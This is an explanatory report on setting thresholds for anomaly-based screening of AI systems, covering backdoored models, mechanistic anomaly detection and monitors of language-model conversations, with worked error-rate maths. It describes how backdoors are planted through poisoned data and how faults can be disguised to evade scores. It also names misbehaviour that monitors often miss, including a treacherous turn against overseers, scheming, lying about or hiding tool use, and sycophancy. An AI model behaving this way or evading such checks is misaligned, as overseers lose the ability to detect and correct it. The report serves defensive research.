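# Setting detection thresholds when AI systems are screened for anomalies: wrongly rejected good candidates and missed faults

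## What is anomaly-based screening of AI systems, and what does its threshold decide?

Anomaly-based screening checks AI systems for hidden defects by comparing them with known good examples. The screener scores each system by how unusual it looks and rejects it if the score is above a threshold. The idea is older than its use on AI models. Gates and Taylor, in *Challenging the Anomaly Detection Paradigm*, trace it in computer security to a 1987 paper by Dorothy Denning, who assumed that malicious behaviour on a computer differs detectably from normal use.

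The candidate is whatever is being inspected, which may be a whole trained model, an update to a model, or one input, output or action of a running system. The fault is the hidden defect the screener is looking for. A standard example is the backdoor, or trojan, which is planted behaviour that appears only when a secret trigger is present. Attackers commonly plant one by adding poisoned examples to the training data, each pairing the trigger with the answer the attacker wants. Training minimises error on the clean and poisoned examples together, so the model learns both the ordinary task and the exception. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the final report of a US intelligence research programme called TrojAI, describes image classifiers that misread a traffic sign when a coloured polygon appears on it. It also describes language models that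 answer a question correctly and then drift into an advertisement for a fictional product if the prompt contained the trigger phrase.

Ordinary testing is a poor defence against backdoors, because a backdoored model can do as well as a clean one on every test its owner has. Pasini, Kim and Tonella (2026) point out in *Detecting Trojaned DNNs via Spectral Regression Analysis* that the owner has no access to the poisoned examples and does not know which answer the attacker chose, and that the available test data do not contain the trigger.

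### The procedure

1. The screener collects good examples of the same kind as the candidate: clean models if the candidate is a model, trustworthy updates if it is an update, and so on.
2. The screener defines an anomaly score, a number that grows as a candidate departs further from the good examples.
3. The screener computes the score of the candidate.
4. The screener compares that score with a threshold and rejects the candidate if the score is higher.

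A rejected candidate can be investigated more deeply instead of being filtered out, an option that Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) mention in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*.

Much of the ingenuity goes into the anomaly score in step 2. *STRIP* (2019) describes a simple one for screening the inputs of an image classifier. The screener makes many copies of an incoming image, superimposes other images on them, and runs the classifier on all of them. For each copy, the classifier returns a probability y<sub>i</sub> for every class i, and the screener computes the Shannon entropy of those probabilities, −Σ y<sub>i</sub> log<sub>2</sub> y<sub>i</sub>, which measures how undecided the classifier is. With ten classes, the entropy ranges from 0, when one class has all the probability, to about 3.3, when the probability is spread evenly. The screener then adds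 up the entropies and normalises the sum. Blending an ordinary image with others should leave the classifier unsure, but if the image contains a trigger, the classifier should keep returning the attacker's class, because the trigger overrides whatever else is in the picture. Low entropy is therefore suspicious, and flipping its sign gives the anomaly score for step 2.

The threshold in step 4 usually comes from a calibration set, a group of examples whose status is known and whose scores the screener uses to place the threshold. Often every example in the set is benign because the screener has no others. Preferably, the set does not reuse the examples that went into building the score, since those tend to look more normal than new ones. *PoTS* (2025) gives an example in which an auditor checks someone else's training of a language model. The auditor runs the training several times with different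 randomness and records how far apart the results are. The threshold is a quantile of those distances (the value that a chosen share of them stays below), and the auditor flags any training step at which the trainer's model is further away than that.

### Why look for departures instead of known faults

Searching for faults that resemble past examples is the obvious alternative to anomaly-based screening, but it tends to work poorly. *Deep Learning for Anomaly Detection* (2020), a review of the wider field, lists several reasons. Anomalies are rare, so there are few examples to learn from, and they remain unknown until they occur. One class of anomaly may also have nothing in common with another, so even a good collection of old faults may be of little help in detecting new ones.

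Reese and colleagues built backdoor triggers that work only on one class of object, at one position in the image, or in one colour, and others that change the colour of the whole picture, like a sepia filter. Many detection methods of the time searched for a small patch that causes a drastic change in the model's answer, but a filter over the whole image contains no such patch. Johnston and colleagues treat such assumptions as the key difference between backdoor detection and anomaly detection. Backdoor detection typically assumes a rare codeword or pattern in the input, while anomaly detection looks for departures from normal and avoids assumptions about how the bad behaviour arises.

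An anomaly score measures how unusual a model is, which is only a proxy for whether it is harmful. A model that consistently misclassifies one category may contain a backdoor, or it may just be badly trained. Reese and colleagues call false positives "a major issue" throughout their programme, and the research teams had to design filters for them, often because the supposed backdoors were ordinary misclassification errors. A faulty model can also look normal and be missed. Better scores make both errors less common, but as long as either can happen, somebody has to decide how unusual a model must be before it is rejected.

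### A model, an update, a single output

In the first case, a company downloads a model from a public repository. An attacker may have copied a well-known model, fine-tuned a backdoor into it and uploaded the result under a similar name, a threat Reese and colleagues considered. The candidate is the entire model. One way to score it is to compare statistics of its weights with those of clean models, without running it on any input. In the TrojAI programme, this worked best on smaller models for which a reference set existed.

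An update is easier to judge in one respect, because the screener can compare it with the trusted earlier version. MIST, a method by Pasini and colleagues, measures how far fine-tuning has shifted the model's internal activations and rejects the update if the shift is larger than clean fine-tuning would explain.

Screening a single output requires a different notion of normal. In mechanistic anomaly detection, the screener flags an output when the model produced it by an unusual internal process, even if the output looks fine. *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), introduces the idea with the example of a diamond in a vault. Several cameras watch the diamond, and a model predicts very accurately what they will show over the next hour. The owner wants to know whether the diamond will stay in the vault, but the model only predicts pictures. In every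 past case on file, the diamond appeared on camera because it was there.

ARC proposes finding an explanation, in terms of the model's weights, of why the model predicts a diamond in those past cases. Roughly, the explanation is that the cameras keep picking up light from an arrangement of atoms that does not change. In a new case, a robber will swap the diamond for a fake between two frames of video. The model predicts the same picture as before, but the explanation fails because the atoms do not stay where they were. The screener should detect this failure.

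Let f be a function that maps each input to a number, such as how strongly the model predicts an intact diamond. Over the trusted cases, f varies around its average E[f] for normal reasons. For a new input x*, the aim is to determine how much of the difference f(x*) − E[f] those reasons explain and how much requires a new one. This differs from asking whether x* looks strange, because a model may process a strange input normally and an innocuous one abnormally.

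In *Concrete empirical research projects in mechanistic anomaly detection*, Erik Jenner describes a screener who has the model, a set of trusted inputs on which its behaviour is assumed to be normal, and a set of untrusted inputs, some of them anomalous, with no labels showing which. With labels, this would be ordinary supervised learning. One of Jenner's central examples is the treacherous turn, in which an AI behaves well during training for strategic reasons and acts against its overseers once it expects to succeed. Any explanation of the final act would include that expectation, which played no part in explaining the AI's behaviour during training.

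No definition of a "reason" in this sense is generally accepted yet, as ARC acknowledges, so experimenters use a statistical substitute. Johnston and colleagues, for example, model the distribution of a language model's internal activations on trusted prompts and score new prompts by their distance from it. This worked on some tasks but poorly on others. The score measures misbehaviour only indirectly, because statistical distance is a proxy for an unusual reason, which is itself a proxy for misbehaviour.

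The difficulty of screening also depends on whether the candidate is an input or a model. ARC expects it to be "radically easier" to recognise a backdoored input when it arrives than to find the backdoor by examining the model without that input, because the input contains the trigger, which could otherwise be almost anything.

### Two errors and the names for them

A candidate is either benign or faulty, and the screener either accepts or rejects it.

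| | Screener rejects (score above threshold) | Screener accepts (score at or below threshold) |
|---|---|---|
| Benign candidate | False rejection | Correct acceptance |
| Faulty candidate | Caught fault | Missed fault |

The false rejection rate is the share of benign candidates that the screener rejects. The missed-fault rate is the share of faulty candidates that it accepts. These are shares of different groups, so they need not add up to 100%. Neither depends on the base rate, which is the share of all candidates that are faulty before screening. The TrojAI evaluators trained 19,264 models during the programme and put trojans in roughly half of them, a base rate of about 50%, which is convenient for comparing detectors. A company that downloads models from a public repository presumably faces a far lower base rate, which can't be determined from leaderboard results.

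The two error rates have different names in different fields. Most machine learning papers call the false rejection rate the false positive rate, where "positive" means that the test indicates a fault. They call the missed-fault rate the false negative rate, or report its complement, the true positive rate, which is also called the detection rate, recall or sensitivity. Statisticians call false rejections type I errors and missed faults type II errors, and signal detection theorists call them false alarms and misses. *STRIP* uses "false rejection rate" in the same sense as this report and "false acceptance rate" for the missed-fault rate.

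In statistics, the letter α normally stands for a test's intended false rejection rate, but Pasini and colleagues use it for a confidence level of 0.999, which corresponds to an intended false rejection rate of 0.001.

A missed-fault rate means little without the false rejection rate, because a screener that rejects everything misses no faults. *Towards Effective and Robust Neural Trojan Defenses via Input Filtering* (2022) therefore reports STRIP's missed-fault rate at false rejection rates of 1%, 5% and 10%. Each pair of rates is an operating point, and the threshold determines which one the screener gets.

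Researchers differ on how to balance missed faults against false rejections. According to *STRIP*, a detection system usually accepts slightly more false rejections to try to minimise missed faults, since a missed fault is a security problem. Pasini and colleagues consider it an advantage that their method's errors are mostly missed faults, because developers can then use it routinely without frequently losing good updates. Both preferences are reasonable, and the anomaly score cannot determine which one a screener should have.

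### A running example

A made-up case makes the trade-off easy to calculate. Suppose that the anomaly scores of benign candidates follow a normal curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and that the scores of faulty candidates follow a normal curve with mean 2 and the same standard deviation. Faulty candidates then score two standard deviations higher on average, but the two curves overlap. The benign mean of 0 and standard deviation of 1 only set the scale, since a screener can subtract the benign average from any score and divide by the benign standard deviation.

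Suppose a candidate scores 1.2. Benign candidates score around 1.2 quite often, and faulty ones do so about one and a half times as often, so the score is some evidence of a fault but far from proof. The screener rejects this candidate if the threshold is 1 and accepts it if the threshold is 1.5, even though the candidate and the quality of the score are the same in both cases. The threshold determines what happens to candidates in the region where the benign and faulty score curves overlap, and therefore whether the screener more often rejects benign candidates or accepts faulty ones.

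Real screening is harder than this example. Benign scores may have a long tail of unusual but harmless cases. Faults as varied as backdoors are unlikely to follow a single curve, and some may get the same scores as benign cases. The largest simplification is that the example treats both curves as known. A screener with a benign calibration set can estimate the benign curve and choose a threshold from it, but can't estimate the fault curve or the missed-fault rate without examples of faults.

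## How does moving the threshold change the two error rates?

Raising the threshold lowers the false rejection rate and raises the missed-fault rate. In the running example, benign scores have mean 0 and faulty scores have mean 2. At threshold t, the false rejection rate is therefore 1 − Φ(t) and the missed-fault rate is Φ(t − 2), where Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal curve that lies below z.

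| Threshold | False rejection rate | Missed-fault rate | Height of faulty curve ÷ height of benign curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.28 | 10% | 24% | 1.8 |
| 1.64 | 5% | 36% | 3.6 |
| 2.33 | 1% | 63% | 14 |
| 3.09 | 0.1% | 86% | 65 |

Even when a score separates good candidates from faulty ones by two standard deviations, a threshold that rejects only one good candidate in a thousand misses about six out of seven faults.

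The last column shows how much the missed-fault rate falls for a given rise in the false rejection rate. Raising the false rejection rate from 0.1% to 0.2% lowers the missed-fault rate from 86% to 81%, while raising it from 10% to 10.1% lowers the missed-fault rate by less than 0.2 percentage points. Avoiding more false rejections therefore adds the most missed faults when the threshold already allows very few false rejections. Whether a given trade is worthwhile depends on how much harm each error does and how rare faults are, which the two curves don't show.

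### ROC and DET curves

The table gives four operating points, but every possible threshold has one. Plotting them all produces the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, with the false rejection rate on the horizontal axis and the share of faults caught on the vertical axis. The curve runs from the bottom left corner, where the threshold is so high that nothing is rejected, to the top right, where it is so low that everything is. Rejecting 30% of candidates at random catches 30% of the faults and loses 30% of the good candidates on average, so random rejection produces the diagonal between those corners. A perfect score would reach the top left corner, where every fault is caught and no good candidate is rejected.

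AUROC is the area under this curve. It is 1 for a perfect score and 0.5 for random rejection, and it equals the probability that a random faulty candidate scores above a random benign one. When the threshold is at a benign candidate's score, the height of the ROC curve is the share of faulty candidates that score higher. The average of these shares over all benign candidates is that probability. It is also the area under the curve, because lowering the threshold from one benign score to the next raises the false rejection rate in equal steps from 0 to 100%. In the running example, the difference between a random faulty score and a random benign score has mean 2 and variance 2, so AUROC is Φ(2/√2), or 0.92.

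Most screeners can tolerate only low false rejection rates, which lie in a thin strip at the left edge of the ROC plot, where the curve is often too steep to read. The detection error trade-off (DET) curve plots the missed-fault rate against the false rejection rate and stretches both axes so that equal distances represent equal numbers of standard deviations on a normal distribution. The running example is a straight line on these axes. Moving the threshold moves the operating point along the line, and a better score shifts the line towards the corner where both error rates are low. The line would tilt if faulty scores had a wider or narrower spread than benign ones.

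### The best rule for a given false rejection rate

A screener could use a rule other than rejecting everything above a threshold, such as rejecting only scores between 2 and 4. The statisticians Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson proved in 1933 which rule misses the fewest faults for a given false rejection rate. Let p₀(x) be the probability of observing x from a benign candidate and p₁(x) the probability of observing it from a faulty one. The best rule rejects x when the likelihood ratio p₁(x)/p₀(x) exceeds a constant c, which the screener chooses to give the desired false rejection rate.

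Adding x to the list of rejected observations raises the false rejection rate by p₀(x) and the share of faults caught by p₁(x). To catch the most faults within a fixed limit on false rejections, the screener should first reject the observations with the highest p₁(x)/p₀(x), because this ratio measures the gain in faults caught relative to the increase in false rejections.

Suppose a rival rule has the same false rejection rate as the likelihood-ratio rule. Let A be the set of observations that only the likelihood-ratio rule rejects, and B the set that only the rival rejects. Because the false rejection rates are equal, benign candidates are as likely to fall in A as in B. Every observation in A has a ratio above c, and every observation in B has a ratio of at most c. Faulty candidates are therefore at least as likely to fall in A as in B, so the rival rule can't catch more faults.

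In the running example, the likelihood ratio at score x is e<sup>2x−2</sup>. It rises with x, so a plain threshold on the score is already the best rule, and no other rule based on the same score can improve on the error rates in the table above. A plain threshold isn't always best, though. If faulty scores instead clustered tightly around 2, with a standard deviation of 0.5, a score of 5 would be about 120 times more likely to come from a benign candidate than from a faulty one. The best rule would then accept a candidate with that score, even though it looks far more anomalous than a typical fault.

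Anomaly-based screening usually has no p₁ to put in the numerator. A screener who rejects whatever is least probable among benign candidates implicitly assumes that p₁ is the same everywhere, so that faults are equally likely to take any form. The lemma guarantees that this rule is optimal if the assumption is true, and gives no guarantee otherwise.

### What AUROC leaves out

AUROC weights all false rejection rates equally, including those that nobody would accept. The range from 0 to 1% contributes at most 0.01 to the total area, even if a screener will only ever operate in that range. Two invented scores, both with the running example's AUROC of 0.92, show how much this can matter.

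- **Some faults are invisible.** 84% of faulty candidates score above every benign one, and the other 16% are indistinguishable from benign candidates. At a false rejection rate of 1%, the screener misses about 16% of faults.
- **Some good candidates are very odd.** 8% of benign candidates score above every faulty one, and the other 92% score below every faulty one. At a false rejection rate of 1%, the screener misses all the faults.

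AUROC also does not depend on the values of the scores. Those values matter in the TrojAI programme, which originally ranked backdoor detectors mainly by cross-entropy. Each detector gave a probability p that a model contained a trojan. The penalty was −ln p for a trojaned model and −ln(1 − p) for a clean one, averaged over all models. A detector that always answers 0.5 gets a penalty of 0.69. For a clean model, the penalty is 2.3 at a probability of 0.9 and 6.9 at 0.999, and it grows without limit as p approaches 1.

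According to Reese and colleagues, early detectors often classified models correctly when the evaluators used a threshold of 0.5, but the detectors' probabilities were poorly calibrated, and the teams spent considerable time adjusting them. The teams also learned to clip extreme values, which avoids the worst penalties but does not make a detector better at telling a trojaned model from a clean one. The programme eventually made AUROC its main metric so that teams would concentrate on separating the two.

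One weight-analysis pipeline computed statistics such as means, norms and singular values from a model's weights and passed them to a classifier trained on both clean and trojaned models. Its AUROC was 0.95 in both round 15, on language models, and round 16, on reinforcement learning agents, so it ranked models equally well each time. But its cross-entropy was 0.09 in round 15 and 0.23 in round 16, which means its probabilities were much further from the truth in round 16. Reese and colleagues attribute such variation to occasional wrong answers given with high confidence. In round 18, on malware classifiers, AUROC was 0.72, and cross-entropy was 0.97, worse than if the pipeline had answered 0.5 for every model.

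The change of metric makes sense for a research competition, which aims to find the most informative score, but AUROC doesn't evaluate the choice of threshold. If a team divided all its probabilities by 100, its AUROC would stay the same, but a threshold of 0.5 would reject nothing. An organisation that wants to use one of these detectors needs to know the missed-fault rate at a false rejection rate it can accept, and it can't calculate that from a leaderboard AUROC.

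### Moving a threshold or improving a score

Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, do report missed faults at stated false rejection rates. They wanted to know whether monitors that read a language model's conversations can recognise kinds of misbehaviour absent from their training data. Existing monitors are hard to test for this because developers have trained them on vast collections of known failures. The researchers therefore trained their own on a deliberately narrow set of about 85,000 conversations, labelled safe or unsafe, and held back seven kinds of failure for testing:

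- jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safety training
- lying about tools that failed or never existed
- hiding the use of tools from the user
- writing insecure code
- scheming
- extreme sycophancy
- trying to control the user

The basic monitor is a guard model, a language model fine-tuned to estimate the probability that a conversation is unsafe. The researchers added detectors that measure how unfamiliar a conversation is. One computes the Mahalanobis distance √((h − μ)ᵀΣ⁻¹(h − μ)), where h is the guard model's final-layer activations on the new conversation, and μ and Σ are the mean and covariance matrix of those activations on safe training conversations. This is roughly the number of standard deviations from the mean, corrected for activations that tend to vary together. Another uses perplexity, which measures how badly a language model trained on safe conversations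 predicts the text of a new one.

The combined score is the guard model's score plus a weighted detector score. The researchers chose the largest weight that did not reduce the guard model's success on familiar unsafe conversations, so the held-back failures did not affect the choice. They set each threshold so that the desired share of 2,160 familiar, safe test conversations scored above it. With guard models built on Gemma 2 9B, a mid-sized open model from Google, the average missed-fault rates over the seven kinds of failure were as follows.

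| False rejection rate | Guard model | Guard model + perplexity | Guard model + Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 66.3% | 64.0% | 65.1% |
| 1% | 61.2% | 56.9% | 56.9% |
| 2% | 55.9% | 51.8% | 43.7% |

The share of faults caught rises down the table from 33.7% to 44.1% for the guard model, and from 34.9% to 56.3% for the guard model with the Mahalanobis detector. For the Mahalanobis result at 1%, the paper gives 43.1% of faults caught in one place and 44.8% in another, which would turn the tie with perplexity into a narrow lead.

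In the table, the threshold changes down each column and the score changes across each row. When the guard model's threshold is moved so that it rejects 2% of safe conversations instead of 1%, it misses 5.3 percentage points fewer faults. Adding the Mahalanobis detector at 1% gives a reduction nearly as large, 4.3 points, without rejecting any more of the familiar safe conversations.

How much a better score helps depends on the threshold. The Mahalanobis detector is worth only 1.2 points at a false rejection rate of 0.5%, but 12.2 points at 2%. It is worse than perplexity at 0.5% and clearly better at 2%, so the two ROC curves cross, and which monitor is better depends on the chosen false rejection rate.

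The averages also hide large differences between kinds of failure. At a false rejection rate of 1%, the guard model caught 82.7% of the controlling conversations, 2.8% of those with hidden tool use and 0.0% of the insecure code. Rejecting 1% of conversations at random would have caught more insecure code. Small changes to the threshold would not help much, so detecting insecure code requires a different score. Even the Mahalanobis detector caught only 1.8% of it.

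Feng and colleagues examined why the detectors help with different failures. Perplexity is averaged over the whole conversation, so it works when many words are unusual, as in gushing flattery. A lie about a failed tool call may involve only a few odd words, which barely change the average. The Mahalanobis detector helped most with failures whose activations lay far from the line along which familiar safe and unsafe conversations were spread.

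Adding a new kind of evidence can also take less compute than enlarging the model. In the Qwen2.5 family, a 1.5-billion-parameter guard model combined with both detectors caught 36.7% of faults at the 1% threshold, while a 32-billion-parameter guard model alone caught 36.0%. But the 1% rate of rejecting harmless conversations holds only for familiar ones. The guard model with the Mahalanobis detector rejected 98.4% of harmless conversations translated into Swahili.

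### What limits every threshold

Better scores reduce the overlap between benign and faulty candidates, but some overlap may be real because some good candidates resemble faulty ones. TrojAI's evaluators looked for clean models of this kind in the first twelve rounds. They took each team's best detector, applied a threshold of 0.5 to its output, and counted how many teams judged each clean model correctly. In most rounds, at least half the teams misjudged between 4% and 14% of the clean models, including 36 of 252 in round 5. When several teams misjudge the same model, the cause is probably the model rather than one team's method. To accept such models, a screener has to raise the threshold above their scores, which also lets through every faulty model that scores below the new threshold.

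These models may contain weaknesses that nobody planted. The programme first called them "natural trojans", but the evaluators later preferred "natural vulnerabilities" because "trojan" implies intent. Reese and colleagues give the example of a model that classifies buildings in aerial photographs. Schools often have a soccer field and military bases rarely do, so the model may learn to treat the field as proof of a school. An adversary could then disguise a base by building a soccer field on it. The model is clean because nobody tampered with it, but the field works much like a trigger. Rejecting this model counts as a false rejection in the statistics, although the warning might be useful to its owner.

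The evaluators also tested whether natural vulnerabilities had distorted the programme's results. They searched for small patches that would make round 11's traffic sign classifiers misclassify a sign, as a planted trigger does. They found such patches for clean models, but these were less reliable than planted triggers, which work almost every time. Reese and colleagues conclude that natural vulnerabilities did not appear to interfere with the metrics. But only 1 of the 108 clean models in round 11 was misjudged by at least half the teams, so the test is weak evidence about rounds in which such misjudgements were ten times as common.

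An attacker who knows how the score works can also create overlap by making a fault look ordinary.

*On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem* (Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues, 2024) examines how bad the two error rates can get in theory. It considers a detector that receives a trained model and some additional clean data, and has to decide whether an attacker replaced part of the training data. The detector's average error is the mean of its false rejection rate and its missed-fault rate. Random guessing gives an average error of 50%, which is the diagonal of the ROC plot. The paper calls a detector universal if its average error stays below some limit for every pair of clean and backdoored data distributions that are at least a fixed total variation distance apart. This distance runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with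 no overlap. The definition requires a minimum distance because detection is hopeless when the two distributions are identical.

Pichler and colleagues prove that if there are infinitely many possible data points, no universal detector can do better than guessing, even when given the training data itself and the exact distribution of clean data. If the number of possible data points is finite, say K, the detector needs a training set of a minimum size. For large K, that is at least about √(βK · ln(1/2r)) examples, where r is the permitted average error and 1 − β is the minimum distance between the distributions.

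A simple example makes the square root plausible. Suppose clean data are spread evenly over K images, and an attacker secretly picks a random thousandth of those images and draws all the training data from it. The clean and training distributions then hardly overlap (their distance is 0.999), but the training set looks like a random selection from all K images until an image repeats. As in the birthday problem, repeats only become likely once the number of examples approaches the square root of the number of images in the secret set.

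For β = 0.001 and an average error of 10%, Pichler and colleagues calculate that universal detection would require at least 10<sup>942</sup> training examples for MNIST, a collection of handwritten digit images. For Iris, a small table of flower measurements, the bound is only in the tens. They also prove that a detector with access to the training data and the clean distribution can succeed if K is small enough.

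The impossibility result rests on very strong assumptions. K counts every possible arrangement of pixels, almost all of which look like static, while real photographs are a tiny and highly structured subset. The detector must also cope with the worst possible pair of distributions. Pichler and colleagues say that detection can work in specific scenarios, and many TrojAI detectors did well against the kinds of trojan they had trained on. The theorem rules out a guarantee against all backdoors, but a detector could still have a useful missed-fault rate for the backdoors that attackers actually plant.

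The universal detector lacks p₁, the numerator of the likelihood ratio. In the construction above, a detector given the attacker's secret set could apply the Neyman-Pearson rule to a single training example by checking whether it belongs to the set. Backdoored examples always belong to the set and clean examples belong to it only one time in a thousand, so the average error would be 0.05%.

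## Where should the threshold sit, given the costs of errors and the rarity of faults?

A screener can choose a threshold by putting a cost on each kind of error and minimising the total. Let π be the base rate, C<sub>M</sub> the cost of missing a fault and C<sub>R</sub> the cost of rejecting a good candidate. If the screener misses a share M of the faulty candidates and rejects a share F of the benign ones, the average cost per candidate is

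π · C<sub>M</sub> · M + (1 − π) · C<sub>R</sub> · F

Correct decisions have zero cost in this formula, so each cost measures how much worse an error is than the correct decision. For a downloaded model, C<sub>R</sub> might be the price of finding a replacement, and C<sub>M</sub> the damage a backdoor does before somebody notices it.

Consider all the candidates with one particular score x. Accepting them adds π · C<sub>M</sub> · p₁(x) to the average cost, and rejecting them adds (1 − π) · C<sub>R</sub> · p₀(x). Rejection is therefore cheaper when

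p₁(x)/p₀(x) > (1 − π) · C<sub>R</sub> / (π · C<sub>M</sub>)

This is the Neyman-Pearson rule again, except that the costs and the base rate now determine the constant c.

Equivalently, the screener should reject a candidate with score x when its probability q of being faulty exceeds C<sub>R</sub>/(C<sub>R</sub> + C<sub>M</sub>), because accepting it costs q · C<sub>M</sub> on average and rejecting it costs (1 − q) · C<sub>R</sub>. When a miss costs 100 times as much as a false rejection, that limit is 1/101, so the screener should reject even a candidate that is 98% likely to be fine.

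In the running example, the likelihood ratio is e<sup>2x−2</sup>, so the best threshold is 1 + ½ ln c. The table shows the results for 10,000 candidates, 1% of them faulty, with a false rejection costing 1 unit.

| Cost of a miss | Best threshold | False rejection rate | Missed-fault rate | Total cost | Cost of accepting everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.30 | 0.05% | 90% | 95 | 100 |
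| 10 | 2.15 | 1.6% | 56% | 716 | 1,000 |
| 100 | 1.0 | 16% | 16% | 3,157 | 10,000 |

If the two errors are equally costly, screening is hardly worthwhile. The best threshold then catches only a tenth of the faults, because lowering it would reject more additional good candidates than faulty ones. If a miss costs 100 units, screening removes about two thirds of the cost of accepting every candidate.

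Nobody knows these costs exactly, but small mistakes in estimating them do little harm. If a miss costs 100 units and the screener assumes 50, the threshold moves up by 0.35 and the total cost rises by 9%. If the screener assumes 10, the total cost rises by 82%. A rough estimate of the cost ratio is good enough if it has the right order of magnitude.

### Why rare faults make most rejections wrong

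The base rate matters as much as the cost of a miss because the rule multiplies the two. The best threshold is 2.15 both when 0.1% of candidates are faulty and a miss costs 100 units, and when 1% are faulty and a miss costs 10 units.

The base rate also affects what share of rejected candidates are faulty, even when the score and threshold stay the same. At a false rejection rate of 1%, the running example's screener misses 63% of faults. Among 10,000 candidates of which 1% are faulty, it rejects 99 good ones and 37 faulty ones, so 27% of its rejections are correct. If 0.1% are faulty, it rejects 100 good ones and about 4 faulty ones, so under 4% are correct. At the TrojAI programme's base rate of about 50%, the figure would be 97%.

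Most rejections are right only if the false rejection rate is lower than the share of faults caught multiplied by π/(1 − π), where π is the share of candidates that are faulty. If 1% are faulty, the running example meets this condition only at thresholds above about 2.9, and at that point the screener already misses 82% of faults.

Rare faults pose the same problem in computer security. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, Axelsson (1999) argued that false alarms are the limiting factor in an intrusion detector's performance. In the journal version, Axelsson (2000) imagines a system that writes a million audit records a day and suffers two intrusions a day, each leaving ten records, so only 20 records in a million are signs of an intrusion. Even if the detector recognises all 20, only about two thirds of its alarms are right when it flags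 one innocent record in 100,000, and only about 2% are right when it flags one in 1,000. Missing some intrusions has much less effect on the share of correct alarms. At one false alarm per 100,000 innocent records, lowering the detection rate from 100% to 70% reduces that share only from 66% to 58%.

A low share of correct rejections isn't by itself a reason to raise the threshold. In the earlier case where a miss costs 100 units, only 5% of rejections are correct at the threshold with the lowest total cost, and raising it would add more in missed-fault costs than it saved. But the calculation assumes someone acts on every rejection. Axelsson expected a lone security officer who saw mostly false alarms to start ignoring every alarm, even with enough time to investigate each one. If that happens, the real missed-fault rate is close to 100% whatever the threshold. An organisation whose staff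 must respond to rejections may therefore need a higher threshold than the formula gives.

### Rules that leave out the costs

Many screeners set thresholds using rules that don't require a cost for each type of error. Each rule still implies a cost ratio, which the formula can calculate from the resulting threshold.

**A cap on the false rejection rate**, such as 1%, is the simplest. It requires only benign examples and makes the number of lost good candidates predictable, which probably explains its popularity. The same cap can be sensible at one base rate and careless at another, though. (Other rules limit the share of wrong rejections in a whole batch.)

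**Youden's J**, which the statistician William Youden proposed for medical tests in 1950, is the share of faults caught minus the false rejection rate. Maximising J minimises the sum of the two error rates, giving them equal weight. On the ROC plot, it selects the point furthest above the diagonal. When faults are rare, equal weight on the rates means very unequal weight on individual errors. If 1% of candidates are faulty, one percentage point of the false rejection rate is 99 good candidates in 10,000, while one point of the missed-fault rate is a single faulty candidate. Maximising J therefore gives a missed fault 99 times the weight of a false rejection.

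**The F-score** combines precision, which is the share of rejections that are right, with the share of faults caught. In the version called F0.5, precision has more weight:

F0.5 = 1.25 · caught / (1.25 · caught + 0.25 · missed + false)

Here "caught", "missed" and "false" are the numbers of caught faults, missed faults and false rejections. In the denominator, a false rejection counts four times as much as a missed fault, although a missed fault also lowers the number caught.

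The next table applies these rules to the running example. For each threshold, the implied cost is the number of false rejections that would have to be as bad as one miss for that threshold to be the best choice.

| Rule | Threshold, 1% faulty | Implied cost of a miss | Threshold, 0.1% faulty | Implied cost of a miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% cap on false rejections | 2.33 | 7 | 2.33 | 70 |
| Youden's J | 1.0 | 99 | 1.0 | 999 |
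| F0.5 | 2.9 | 2.4 | 3.5 | 7 |

The costs of a miss implied by J and F0.5 differ by a factor of more than 40 when 1% of candidates are faulty, and by more than 100 when 0.1% are. A screener who chooses between them by convention makes a large decision about costs without noticing. Another drawback of F0.5 is that its best threshold depends on the share of faulty candidates in the calibration set. If 27% of the running example's candidates were faulty, the F0.5 threshold would be about 1.8 instead of 2.9.

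### Choosing an alarm level for fine-tuned checkpoints

That 27% comes from a real monitor, described in *Trait-Space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (Nghiem, Ho and colleagues, 2026), which used F0.5 to help choose the alarm level. Emergent misalignment is the tendency of a model to misbehave broadly after narrow training. For example, models fine-tuned on insecure code have recommended dangerous actions in unrelated conversations. Testing every checkpoint, or saved version, of a model during training takes a lot of compute, so the researchers looked for a signal in the model's internal activations that would take less.

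The researchers began with seven traits: honesty, helpfulness, harmlessness, power-seeking, corrigibility (accepting correction), sycophancy and confidence. For each trait, they prompted the original model with instructions that expressed it and instructions that contradicted it, and took the difference between the average activations as the trait's direction. During fine-tuning, they ran 115 neutral prompts through the model every ten steps and measured how far its average activation had moved along each direction.

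A random forest, a standard machine learning method that averages many decision trees, then predicted the misalignment rate from those seven numbers. GPT-4o judged the answers to 72 open-ended questions, and the true rate was the share of usable answers it scored below 30 out of 100 for alignment. Unlike a pure anomaly detector, the monitor had learned from checkpoints known to be misaligned.

The researchers trained the monitor on four open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters and four datasets: insecure code, harmful medical advice, a mixture with some harmful requests, and ordinary mathematics. They fine-tuned each model on each dataset three times with different random seeds, producing 624 checkpoints. To choose the alarm level, they trained the monitor on two seeds and tested it on the third, repeating this until each seed had been used for testing. The counts below are calculated from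 the rates they report.

| Alarm level | Dangerous checkpoints | Missed | False alarms | Precision | F0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 188 | 30 (16.0%) | 6 (1.4%) | 96.3% | 93.6% |
| 6% | 167 | 14 (8.4%) | 10 (2.2%) | 93.9% | 93.4% |

F0.5 is highest at 5%, but Nghiem and colleagues chose 6% because its F0.5 is nearly the same and its missed-fault rate is about half the rate at 5%.

The higher threshold misses fewer faults and raises more false alarms because it also changes which checkpoints count as dangerous. The monitor raises an alarm when a checkpoint's predicted misalignment rate exceeds the threshold, and the checkpoint counts as dangerous when its true rate does. Moving the threshold from 5% to 6% therefore reclassified 21 dangerous checkpoints as safe. The two rows are results for slightly different tasks, so they don't show what would happen if the researchers moved the alarm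 and kept the definition of danger fixed.

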